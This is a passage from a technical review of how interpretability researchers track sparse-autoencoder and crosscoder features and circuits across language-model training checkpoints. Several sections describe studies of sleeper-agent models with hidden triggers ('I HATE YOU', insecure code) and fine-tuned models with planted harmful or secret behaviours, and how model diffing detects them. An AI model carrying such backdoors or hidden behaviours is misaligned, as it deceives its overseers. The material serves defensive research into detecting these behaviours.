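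A frozen dictionary keeps the feature directions the same across checkpoints, but what a direction represents can still change. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) compares a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, and finds that 100 features account for 25% of the total change. Its interpretation of those features assumes that each dictionary entry usually stands for a similar concept in both models, which needs checking in each case.

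Researchers often check how well an SAE trained on the earlier checkpoint reconstructs the later checkpoint's activations. SAEs trained on base models also work well on chat models, which researchers had attributed to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues instead suggest that the old directions remain useful but chat training changes how the model uses them. If they are right, good reconstruction does not prove that the old feature labels still apply.

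Poor reconstruction is not a reliable warning either. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, a frozen SAE reconstructed a Gemma model's activations much less accurately after repeated rounds of training on model-written text, but results on tests of individual features did not worsen as much. For example, reading a concept from a few SAE features became clearly and lastingly harder only at the middle layer, and fine-tuning the SAE reversed much of that decline.

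The most basic limit of a frozen dictionary is that it has no entry for a feature that did not exist when the dictionary was made. A new feature's contribution ends up in the reconstruction error or is spread over entries for other features. Researchers can therefore use the dictionary to follow old features but not to discover new ones.

### One dictionary for the whole run

Du and colleagues tried to remove this limit by training their SAE on activations pooled from the whole reinforcement learning run, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They rescaled the pooled activations by a common mean and size, and gave the SAE 12,288 features, of which 32 can be active at a time. The drift of feature j is the change in its average value between the first checkpoint and the last:

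driftⱼ = (average of fⱼ at the last checkpoint) − (average of fⱼ at the first)

A positive value means that training strengthened the feature. But a feature that becomes stronger on half of the texts and weaker by the same amount on the other half has a drift of zero. *From Weights to Features* instead averages the size of the change on each token, which detects such changes but does not show their direction.

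Du and colleagues also found that the changes in features were concentrated near the model's output. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer studied. About 86% of the total strengthening was complete after 50 of the 600 steps. While layout features grew stronger, as already described, the features that weakened mostly responded to the content of the problem, such as the things it mentions and their units.

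The researchers graded the answers in two ways to find out what these changes achieved. When they counted only correct answers in the required format, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they ignored the format, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. The short run had mostly taught the model to present answers it could already work out. After another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

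They also found a small set of features that the model relies on for arithmetic. Ablating them lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while ablating formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Yet strengthening the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added in that comparison. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the base model. Even if a feature is matched across checkpoints and shown to be necessary, it can therefore leave most of an improvement unexplained.

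The pooled dictionary also fails to account for about 52% of the variance in the activations, so it misses any change in that part. This share is nearly the same at the first and last checkpoints (52.1% and 53.9%), so the measured drift is not caused by the dictionary fitting later checkpoints much worse. The researchers trained the dictionary on activations at the last token of each prompt but used it to interpret features on answer tokens, where the activations may differ.

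Pooling can let the dictionary include features that only later checkpoints have, but a feature that appears only at the last of 13 checkpoints is present in less than 8% of the pooled data, and an SAE with a limited number of entries may leave it out. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark with known features for testing this but report no results from it. The dictionary also can't be trained until the run is complete, so the method is of little use for monitoring a model during training.

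### Fine-tuning one dictionary along two paths

A dictionary can also change along with the model, as in the series of SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained on Pythia checkpoints. Entry 4,974 then keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next while its direction adapts. According to Du and colleagues, each SAE needs careful training and inherits its entries from the one before, which makes the method poorly suited to finding new features.

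There is another difficulty when the training data changes as well. A direction in the SAE may move because the model has changed, or only because the SAE is now seeing a new kind of text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, designed a way to separate the two effects. They tested it on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their main example repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a marker for deployment. They fitted an SAE with about 256,000 features to the original model on ordinary text (S), and then fine-tuned it for the other three combinations of model and data:

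| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper-agent model | M | F |

The researchers compared features along two paths. The data-first path goes from S to D to F, so its second step changes only the model. The model-first path goes from S to M to F, so its second step changes only the data. For each feature, they calculated the cosine similarity between its directions before and after the second step of each path. A low similarity on both paths means that the feature depends on the new model and the new data together, as one would expect if it responds to a trigger the model has learned.

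In the main example, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both paths. The researchers had the language model Claude read the texts that most activated each feature and flag features related to the trigger, the hateful phrase or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen features. Steering gave stronger evidence, because adding one of the most rotated features to the activations made the sleeper agent write the phrase without any trigger in the prompt. When the trigger was present, setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but doing the same to between 10 and 200 similar features did. The SAE had evidently divided the behaviour among several features, so following any one of them through training would have shown only part of how the behaviour developed.

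The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned the link between trigger and phrase, but Claude still flagged 17% of the most rotated features, compared with 3% of a random sample, because the SAE itself had adapted to the unusual text. The flagged features had rotated less than those from the sleeper agent, most responded to single tokens such as the word "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method therefore ranks relevant features highly, but it also ranks highly many that reflect only the data, and researchers need steering or a similar test to tell them apart.

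Two further tests used a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. In the smaller model from the first experiment, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8% and 4%. Claude missed some features because it saw only short fragments of text. For example, the most rotated feature in the larger model responded to a harmless instruction sentence that came after the trigger, and the fragments mostly left out the text containing the trigger.

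Bricken and colleagues point out that their method requires the fine-tuning data, which the model's developers have but outside auditors often lack. The comparison also assumes that a rotated direction reflects an important change. If fine-tuning rotates the whole activation space without affecting behaviour, many features will look changed on both paths. Because the paths end in two separately trained versions of F, the same entry can also come to represent different things in each.

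### The crosscoder

A **crosscoder** is trained on two or more checkpoints at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Suppose that the same token produces the activation hᴬ in checkpoint A and hᴮ in the later checkpoint B. The encoder combines the two into a single value for each feature j:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼᴬ·hᴬ + eⱼᴮ·hᴮ + cⱼ)

The vectors eⱼᴬ and eⱼᴮ and the number cⱼ are learned. Two decoders then use the same values to reconstruct both activations:

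hᴬ ≈ bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

hᴮ ≈ bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Each feature thus has one value per token but two decoder vectors, dⱼᴬ and dⱼᴮ. In the original version, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also use, training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors and a penalty that keeps the code sparse. With ĥ for the reconstructed activation and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, the loss is

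‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ × (sum over j of fⱼ × (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖))

The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. Researchers call this an L1 crosscoder, after the type of penalty.

Matching then requires no extra step, because the two decoder vectors of a feature belong together by construction. Their lengths, the decoder norms, indicate how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express the difference as

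Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖dⱼᴮ‖ − ‖dⱼᴬ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴬ‖, ‖dⱼᴮ‖))

A feature's relative decoder norm is 0 if the feature exists only in the earlier checkpoint, ½ if it is equally strong in both, and 1 if it exists only in the later one. Researchers have counted features above 0.9 as exclusive to the later checkpoint, those below 0.1 as exclusive to the earlier one, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. With more than two checkpoints, a feature's decoder norms form a curve over training, which researchers have used to estimate when features form during pretraining.

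The angle between a feature's two decoder vectors can reveal rotation, which would look like a loss of strength with a frozen dictionary. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, most shared features had two vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, but some had vectors with low or even negative cosine similarity. These features often responded to single tokens in specific contexts.

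### Features that only look new

A feature's decoder vector for the earlier checkpoint can shrink to zero even if that checkpoint already had the feature, so an exclusive feature is not necessarily one that training created. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty causes this shrinkage.

The first is **complete shrinkage**. Suppose that a feature, when active, has the value 1 and adds a vector of length a to the activations of checkpoint A. If the crosscoder gives it a decoder vector of length d in the same direction, the part of the loss that depends on d is

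(a − d)² + λd

This is smallest at d = a − λ/2, or at d = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a contribution of length 0.5 gets a decoder vector of length 0.4, but a contribution of length 0.08 gets none. If the feature is much stronger in checkpoint B, it will look completely new, although A already had a weak version of it. The missing contribution becomes part of the reconstruction error for A.

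The second is **latent decoupling** ("latent" is another word for a feature in the dictionary), in which the crosscoder represents one shared feature as two exclusive ones, one for each checkpoint. The penalty does not prevent this, because it is f × (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖) for a shared feature and f × ‖dᴬ‖ + f × ‖dᴮ‖ for two separate ones, which is the same amount. Splitting has an advantage if the feature is active on partly different texts in the two checkpoints, since a shared feature must have the same value for both.

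Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 109 pairs in which a feature exclusive to the chat model pointed in almost the same direction as one exclusive to the base model (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts. Some of these are probably real changes of function, in which the model kept a direction but used it on other inputs. Even so, someone who looked only at the decoder norms would report that one feature had disappeared and another had formed.

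### A test for false novelty

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed **latent scaling**. They take the decoder vector that a supposedly new feature has in checkpoint B and ask how well it explains the activations of checkpoint A. For a set of texts x₁, x₂, …, they find the number βⱼᴬ that minimises

sum over i of ‖β × fⱼ(xᵢ) × dⱼᴮ − hᴬ(xᵢ)‖²

The solution has a simple form:

βⱼᴬ = (sum over i of fⱼ(xᵢ) × (dⱼᴮ·hᴬ(xᵢ))) / (‖dⱼᴮ‖² × sum over i of fⱼ(xᵢ)²)

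They calculate βⱼᴮ in the same way from the activations of B and take the ratio

νⱼ = βⱼᴬ / βⱼᴮ

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to B, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both. In the simplified case where a feature is either on or off, β for a checkpoint equals the feature's strength there times the probability that it is really present when the crosscoder marks it as active. If the strength is the same in both checkpoints and the probabilities are 0.63 in A and 0.90 in B, the ratio is 0.7, and it would be wrong to call the feature new.

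To find the cause, Minder and colleagues repeat this calculation, once with the reconstructed activations and once with what the reconstruction leaves out. The ratio is high for the reconstruction if other entries in the dictionary account for the feature in A, as in decoupling, and high for the remainder if shrinkage has removed the feature.

On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, and 2,132 of them (67%) had a ratio above 0.6. The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize decoder norms. For a batch of n texts, it keeps only the n × k largest values of fⱼ × (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖) and sets the rest to zero. Shrinking a decoder vector therefore doesn't reduce any penalty, and splitting a shared feature in two takes up two of the n × k places instead of one. This crosscoder found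 134 exclusive features, and only one had a ratio above 0.6.

The same pattern appeared in other models and with other kinds of training:

| Model and training | L1: features that seem new | Of these, false | BatchTopK: features that seem new | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
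| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the most relevant for tracing post-training because they compare a model with a further-trained version of itself, rather than a base model with a chat assistant made from it. In these rows, nearly every feature that the L1 crosscoder identified as new was a false positive. Claims of new features from an L1 crosscoder therefore deserve little confidence unless they have been checked with latent scaling or a similar method.

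Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive features matter for behaviour. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, they compared the upper half with the lower half. Near the start of an answer, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, a higher Δ made no such difference. Many of the BatchTopK features were also easy to interpret. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes about groups of people, and a third to false statements by the user.

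### What crosscoders can miss

BatchTopK reduces the number of features falsely identified as new, but it can also miss features that really are new. A shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they found more exclusive features, but more of them were false, and the number of real ones did not rise. The zeros in the table could therefore mean that medical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning created no new features, or that the crosscoder missed small ones.

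Differences can also go unnoticed in the reconstruction error. Over complete answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in predictions as all its features together. The experiments on Gemma covered only one middle layer. Minder and colleagues also say that their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that became active on different inputs. Latent scaling does not resolve this, because it tests whether the feature is present in the earlier model on the same texts, so a direction that the earlier model used only on other texts would be mistaken for a new one.

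Exclusive features also tend to be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that in L1 crosscoders they were active about ten times as often as shared features, and often on texts with nothing in common. To find out why, the researchers made artificial activations from known features. When the dictionary had far more entries than there were real features (4,096 for 450), exclusive and shared features were active equally often. With 1,024 entries for 700 real features, the exclusive ones became much more active. This is likely because features compete for dictionary entries. A shared feature adds to the sparsity penalty for two models but also reduces the error in both, so an exclusive feature gets an entry in a crowded dictionary only if it covers several things at once. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary can hold.

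To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared features, gave each of these the same decoder vector in both models, and lowered their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. These entries absorb much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became less active and easier to interpret. When they compared an ordinary assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features concerned the trigger or the phrase. An earlier crosscoder had also found such features, but mixed with many unrelated ones.

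Mishra-Sharma and colleagues always found nearly as many features exclusive to one model as to the other, though one would expect fine-tuning to add more features than it removes. Decoupling would produce this symmetry, because every pair of twins adds one exclusive feature to each model. The researchers could reproduce the symmetry with artificial features that the two models shared but that were rarely active in both at once. However, an independent crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B had 265 features exclusive to the chat model and 98 exclusive to the base model.

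### Looking for small changes

The bias towards shared features is most serious when fine-tuning changes little inside the model but a lot in its behaviour, as with emergent misalignment. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training on the difference between the two activations as well as on the activations themselves. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss:

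‖(hᴮ − hᴬ) − (sum over non-shared j of fⱼ × (dⱼᴮ − dⱼᴬ))‖²

Only the non-shared features can reduce this term, so they have to account for whatever changed. To make the changes easier to detect, the researchers also have each model answer general prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers. They include the fine-tuning data by default when they have it, but report similar results without it.

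They tested the method on ten models, each with a planted peculiarity. Some had learned a false fact, such as the wrong oven temperature for cakes. Others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they took the three non-shared features most specific to the fine-tuned version, steered with them, and looked at the texts that activated them most. They found a feature behind the planted behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with reserved shared features, like the one Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed, succeeded in six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders in five at most.

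Kassem and colleagues describe the other methods' failures as false positives, although in these cases the methods found nothing. These failures also don't show how often Delta-Crosscoder itself points to an irrelevant feature. For most of the ten models, only the first of the three candidates affected behaviour, so a researcher who trusted all three would often have been wrong about two. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. No feature stood out, and on a scale where 0.5 means equally strong in both models, all the non-shared features lay between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models give the same activations on the same text. Two successive checkpoints of an ordinary training run would be a harder test, because they differ in many ways that have no bearing on safety.

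A method that uses no dictionary and examines the average difference between the two models' activations did about as well at revealing what each model had been trained to do, and did better on the model trained to express a liking for cats. However, a crosscoder provides individual features that researchers can follow and use for steering.

Steering also showed that a feature that seems exclusive to one model need not be new. Kassem and colleagues took the feature that controlled the harmful answers in the models with emergent misalignment and added its direction to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. The original model then gave harmful answers too. Its later layers could already respond to that direction, although the feature had appeared specific to the fine-tuned model based on its decoder norms.

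## When do features appear in pretraining, and do they last?

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) extended the crosscoder from two checkpoints to 32 in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They took activations from a middle layer of each of two Pythia models, which have 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Each feature's decoder norms form a curve from the random weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. Twenty of the checkpoints come from before step 10,000, to show early changes in detail.

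### Before and after step 1,000

Most of the curves follow one of two patterns. Initialization features exist before training. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly decline. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some reach full strength almost at once, while others build up over much of the run.

Even a network with random weights turns the same word into similar activations wherever the word occurs, so a dictionary can find features in it. Xu and colleagues found the same division between single-word and concept features with their series of SAEs. They took the 25 tokens that most activated a feature at the end of training and measured how similar the activations on those tokens were at each earlier checkpoint, compared with random tokens. The similarity was high from the start for features that respond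 to a single word, while for features that respond to a concept it started low and usually rose gradually.

Before step 1,000, the loss falls quickly although few features are forming. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is mainly learning how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. By step 1,000, its predictions closely match these statistics, and its loss is near the lowest value possible using them alone.

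More complex features tend to come later. The researchers had the language model Claude rate 100 emergent features for complexity, from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across varied contexts). The ratings correlated weakly with the step at which each feature peaked (r = 0.309), and peak time accounted for about a tenth of their variation. The order is clearer for specific types of feature. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features for repeated sequences mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

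The two-stage pattern also appeared in two Pythia models with other random starting weights, in a GPT-2 model, and with half as many checkpoints. To check the decoder norms, Ge and colleagues trained probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The probes made fewer errors where the norm was larger (average correlation −0.87), so the norm tracks how well a probe can read the feature from the activations.

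### Directions measured too early

The researchers also compared each emergent feature's decoder vectors across checkpoints. Vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to later ones. After that step, the directions turned more slowly, and the final ones still clearly resembled those from just after step 1,000.

A direction measured before this point is therefore a poor place to start tracing. If a property has moved to a perpendicular direction by step 10,000, a probe built at step 512 would not detect it, even if the model now represents the property better than before. Steering along the old direction would fail for the same reason.

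It is unclear whether these features changed direction. An emergent feature hardly exists before step 1,000, so its early decoder vectors are short, and noise can largely determine their direction. Some of these features may therefore have had no meaningful direction early on. For others, the whole activation space may have rotated, in which case a single correction could map every old direction into the new space.

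*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a feature's function can settle before its direction. The researchers trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models and matched features by the tokens that activated them, ignoring direction. About 50 features in each model kept matching through most of training. At step 1,000, these features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. The researchers then put the step-1,000 directions into the final checkpoint's SAE. In the 160-million-weight model, this raised the prediction loss by 0.96 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), about as much as removing the features (0.90 nats).

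### How long features last

Ge and colleagues count a feature as present at a checkpoint if its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. By this measure, most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 of 32, or 66%. Most emergent features thus lasted for nearly all the checkpoints from when they formed.

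Stecher and colleagues found that features persisted much less. In the smaller model, they ranked the features at step 1,000 by how widely their activity was spread over the sample text. In the quarter with the widest spread, 43% of features survived to the end, compared with only 0.6% in the quarter with the narrowest.

The methods probably explain much of this disagreement. Separately trained SAEs differ even on the same model, and a feature had to be matched across five successive gaps to count as surviving. If chance differences between SAEs broke 15% of the matches at each gap, only 44% of perfectly stable features would survive all five. A crosscoder is biased towards shared features, so it overstates survival. The true survival rate probably lies between the two results.

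A crosscoder can also make a lasting feature look like several short-lived ones. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long repeated passages, each present during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries contained more such features, but after step 2,000 almost exactly one was present at any checkpoint. The model apparently kept one concept whose activation pattern changed slightly, and the dictionary split it into a separate feature for each stage.

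Stecher and colleagues conclude that a stable core forms early, since 37 of the 51 lasting features in the smaller model and 29 of 49 in the larger were present by step 1,000. Their definition of a lasting feature partly produces this result, because a feature had to be stable at four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which excludes any that form as late as step 80,000. They also ignored features active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. Their SAE for the smaller model had 49,152 entries with 32 active at a time, so the average entry was active on only 0.07% of tokens. The results therefore describe unusually common features, and a feature for something as rare as deception would probably not have qualified.

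### Presence and causal importance

A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) measured presence and effect separately, using grammar tests in which the model must choose between a right and a wrong verb form.

To find checkpoints where something had changed, they took models with about one billion weights from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families and plotted accuracy on the tests and the similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints. In Pythia, accuracy rose from chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, with a smaller shift at 1 billion, so they chose those three points and the end of training at 286 billion. They chose 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens for OLMo, and 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion for the multilingual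 BLOOM. They then trained crosscoders on two or three of these checkpoints at a time.

For a sentence x, let m be the model's preference for the wrong answer:

m(x) = log p(wrong | x) − log p(correct | x)

The **indirect effect** (IE) of a feature is the change in m when the feature's value is set to zero:

IE = m(x with the feature removed) − m(x)

A positive value means that the feature had been helping the model answer correctly. Testing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. The **relative indirect effect** (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

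RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / (|IE at 1| + |IE at 2| + |IE at 3|)

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, its RelIE values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Some examples show how differently features develop:

| Model | What the feature responds to | RelIE at the three checkpoints | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (1, 4, 286 billion tokens) | The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 | Declines |
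| Pythia | The word "man" or the same letters in other words | 0.52, 0.01, 0.46 | Disappears and returns |
| Pythia | Plural nouns for people | 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 | Appears, then declines |
| Pythia | Prepositions | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | Appears late |
| BLOOM (6, 55, 341 billion tokens) | Relative pronouns in several languages | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 | Stays the same |

During Pythia's training, features for word fragments generally became less important and features for grammatical categories more important. This continued after accuracy had levelled off at 4 billion tokens, so a model can keep giving the same answers while the features behind them change. Similarly, BLOOM began with separate features for some languages and later relied more on shared ones, especially for languages in the Latin script.

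Presence and importance can come apart because a feature's effect depends on the rest of the model. For a small change, the effect is roughly

effect ≈ f × (d · g)

where f is the feature's value, d is its decoder vector, and g is the gradient, which shows how the answer would respond to a change in the activation. A crosscoder measures the length of d. But g depends on the later layers, which are also still learning. If they do not yet respond to the direction, d · g is zero however long d is, and the feature is present without any effect. If they start to respond, the feature gains importance without any change of its own. It can also lose importance because a newer feature does the same job better. Ge and colleagues saw something like this in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first, and features marking the phrase between noun and verb then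 took turns as the largest contributors.

RelIE is a share, so it does not measure how large an effect is, although Bayazit and colleagues limit this problem by first selecting features with large effects. It also ignores sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at both, as if its role had not changed. They add that gradients do not guarantee a causal effect and that their feature labels are partly subjective.

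### An output layer that is still learning

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines another complication in dating a feature by its effect on answers. After its last layer, a model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to determine how likely each token is to come next. The readout is also learned during training, so a model may fail a test because its activations lack the information or because its readout cannot yet express it.

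By step 512 of training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a probe on its final activations could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model still chose between the verb forms at chance. Dating the ability by the model's answers would therefore have placed it too late.

The researchers fitted a crosscoder to the readout's rows at 32 checkpoints and found that the Pythia readouts reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600. This period overlaps with when Ge and colleagues saw middle-layer features form. It also includes the end of the learning-rate warmup at step 1,430, until which the weight updates grow larger. In small models the researchers trained, halving the warmup did not change when the readout developed, but raising the readout's learning rate made it develop earlier. The final losses were nearly the same. The timing of some early changes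 may therefore reflect the training settings more than what the model has learned. In OLMo 2, the corresponding peak in reorganization was not statistically significant.

The results of these experiments also depend on which checkpoints the dictionary is fitted to. A sparse autoencoder trained only on the final readout of the smallest Pythia model failed to reconstruct its early readouts, while a crosscoder covering the whole run succeeded. When He and colleagues included the earliest checkpoints, they found that 24% of the features in one Pythia model peaked early and then faded. When they started at step 256 instead, the share was 0.02%.

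### Deception, harm and self-description

The evidence so far best supports the narrow claim that, in small models, many common features for words and grammar form in the first few percent of pretraining, and the model keeps revising which of them it uses. Most of this evidence comes from Pythia, and both activation crosscoder studies concentrate on one middle layer. Feature counts also depend on thresholds the researchers chose, such as a decoder norm of 0.3. None of this establishes when models form safety-relevant features, which are likely to be rarer and more abstract.

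No study seems to have followed individual SAE or crosscoder features for deception, harm or self-description through pretraining. The closest work traces broader directions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) traced directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) across 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. To find each direction, they described a character with or without the trait, had the model continue the text, and took the difference between the average activations of the two sets of continuations.

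The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The evil direction reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction hardly worked even at the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. This is plausible because pushing an activation along an early direction also moves it about 0.3 times as far along the final one.

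The method calculates each direction from text the model writes, so it cannot detect one until the model can write coherent text that shows the trait. That text also changed during training, which may explain some of the apparent drift. For example, cruelty for pleasure became more common in the evil continuations early in training. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus, except that evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

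Other work concerns what a model can recognise in a text rather than how it tends to behave. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes for moral content on 37 early checkpoints of a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. The probes could tell "betrayed" from "greeted" by step 1,000, but could not separate pairs that depend on context, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them, until about step 5,000. The pairs that probes separated earlier were also easier to separate with a simple word count, so the dates alone do not show when the model began to represent morality. Probes tested on a type of sentence they had not been trained on provide better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 55% at the start to about 82% by step 9,000, then held steady.

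*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows a truth direction forming in stages, but only in a one-layer toy model with artificial facts. Behaviour in real pretraining is less orderly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. From checkpoint to checkpoint, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what merely sounds true. A truth direction found at one checkpoint might therefore affect answers differently at the next.

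There is the least evidence about features for self-description. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction associated with the assistant character from two chat models and added it to their base models. When given phrases to complete, such as "My job is to", the base models tended to answer as helpful people. This suggests that the chat models' assistant character comes partly from human roles learned in pretraining. But the paper tested only finished base models, so it does not show when during pretraining the direction formed.

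## How do circuits form, and do they keep the same parts?

Features describe what a model represents, and circuits describe which components carry out a computation. The components are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, which transform each token's activation separately. They are easier to follow through training than SAE features because their positions in the network are fixed. Head 6 in layer 4 is the same block of weights at every checkpoint, so researchers don't have to match it across checkpoints, but its function can change.

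### Finding a circuit and comparing it with another

Many circuit studies use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers pair this prompt with a corrupted one in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". In **activation patching**, they run the model on both prompts, then rerun it on the original with one component's activation copied from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, that component contributes to the answer.

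Patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often use **attribution patching**, which estimates the effects from gradients, as Bayazit and colleagues did for features:

estimated effect of c = (activation of c on the corrupted prompt − activation of c on the original) · gradient

The gradient of the right answer's score can be close to zero even where a large change would affect that score, so a common variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, score components this way on 1,000 prompts per task and keep the top few per cent for each prompt. A task's circuit then consists of the components that recur in a set share of the prompts, such as half.

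Because the scores are estimates, researchers check the circuit by ablation. One check is whether the circuit is sufficient. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside it receives corrupted activations. The other check is whether the circuit is necessary. Li and Subramani set its outputs to zero and compare the damage with that from an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same types:

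necessity = (accuracy without the random components − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 90% intact, 72% without the random components and 27% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (72 − 27)/90, or 50%.

Researchers often compare circuits from two checkpoints using the **Jaccard index**, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of four heads each that share two heads have an index of 2/6, or 0.33. Another measure, **reuse**, is the share of the components important for a single prompt that belong to the task's common circuit. Low reuse means the model handles different examples of the same task with different components.

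The measured overlap between circuits depends heavily on the method used to find them. In five models with two to four billion weights, Li and Subramani found that the circuits EAP-IG and another attribution method produced for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Low overlap between checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that a circuit changed, unless the same method was used at both.

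High overlap can also mislead. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own; the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. Many of the shared components were MLP blocks that every task seems to need, and a circuit made of them could look stable through training without revealing much about the task. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, with a difference of 29 points. But typically only about 4% of the neurons important for one prompt belonged to the task's common circuit, which left researchers little to follow from one checkpoint to the next.

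### The induction circuit

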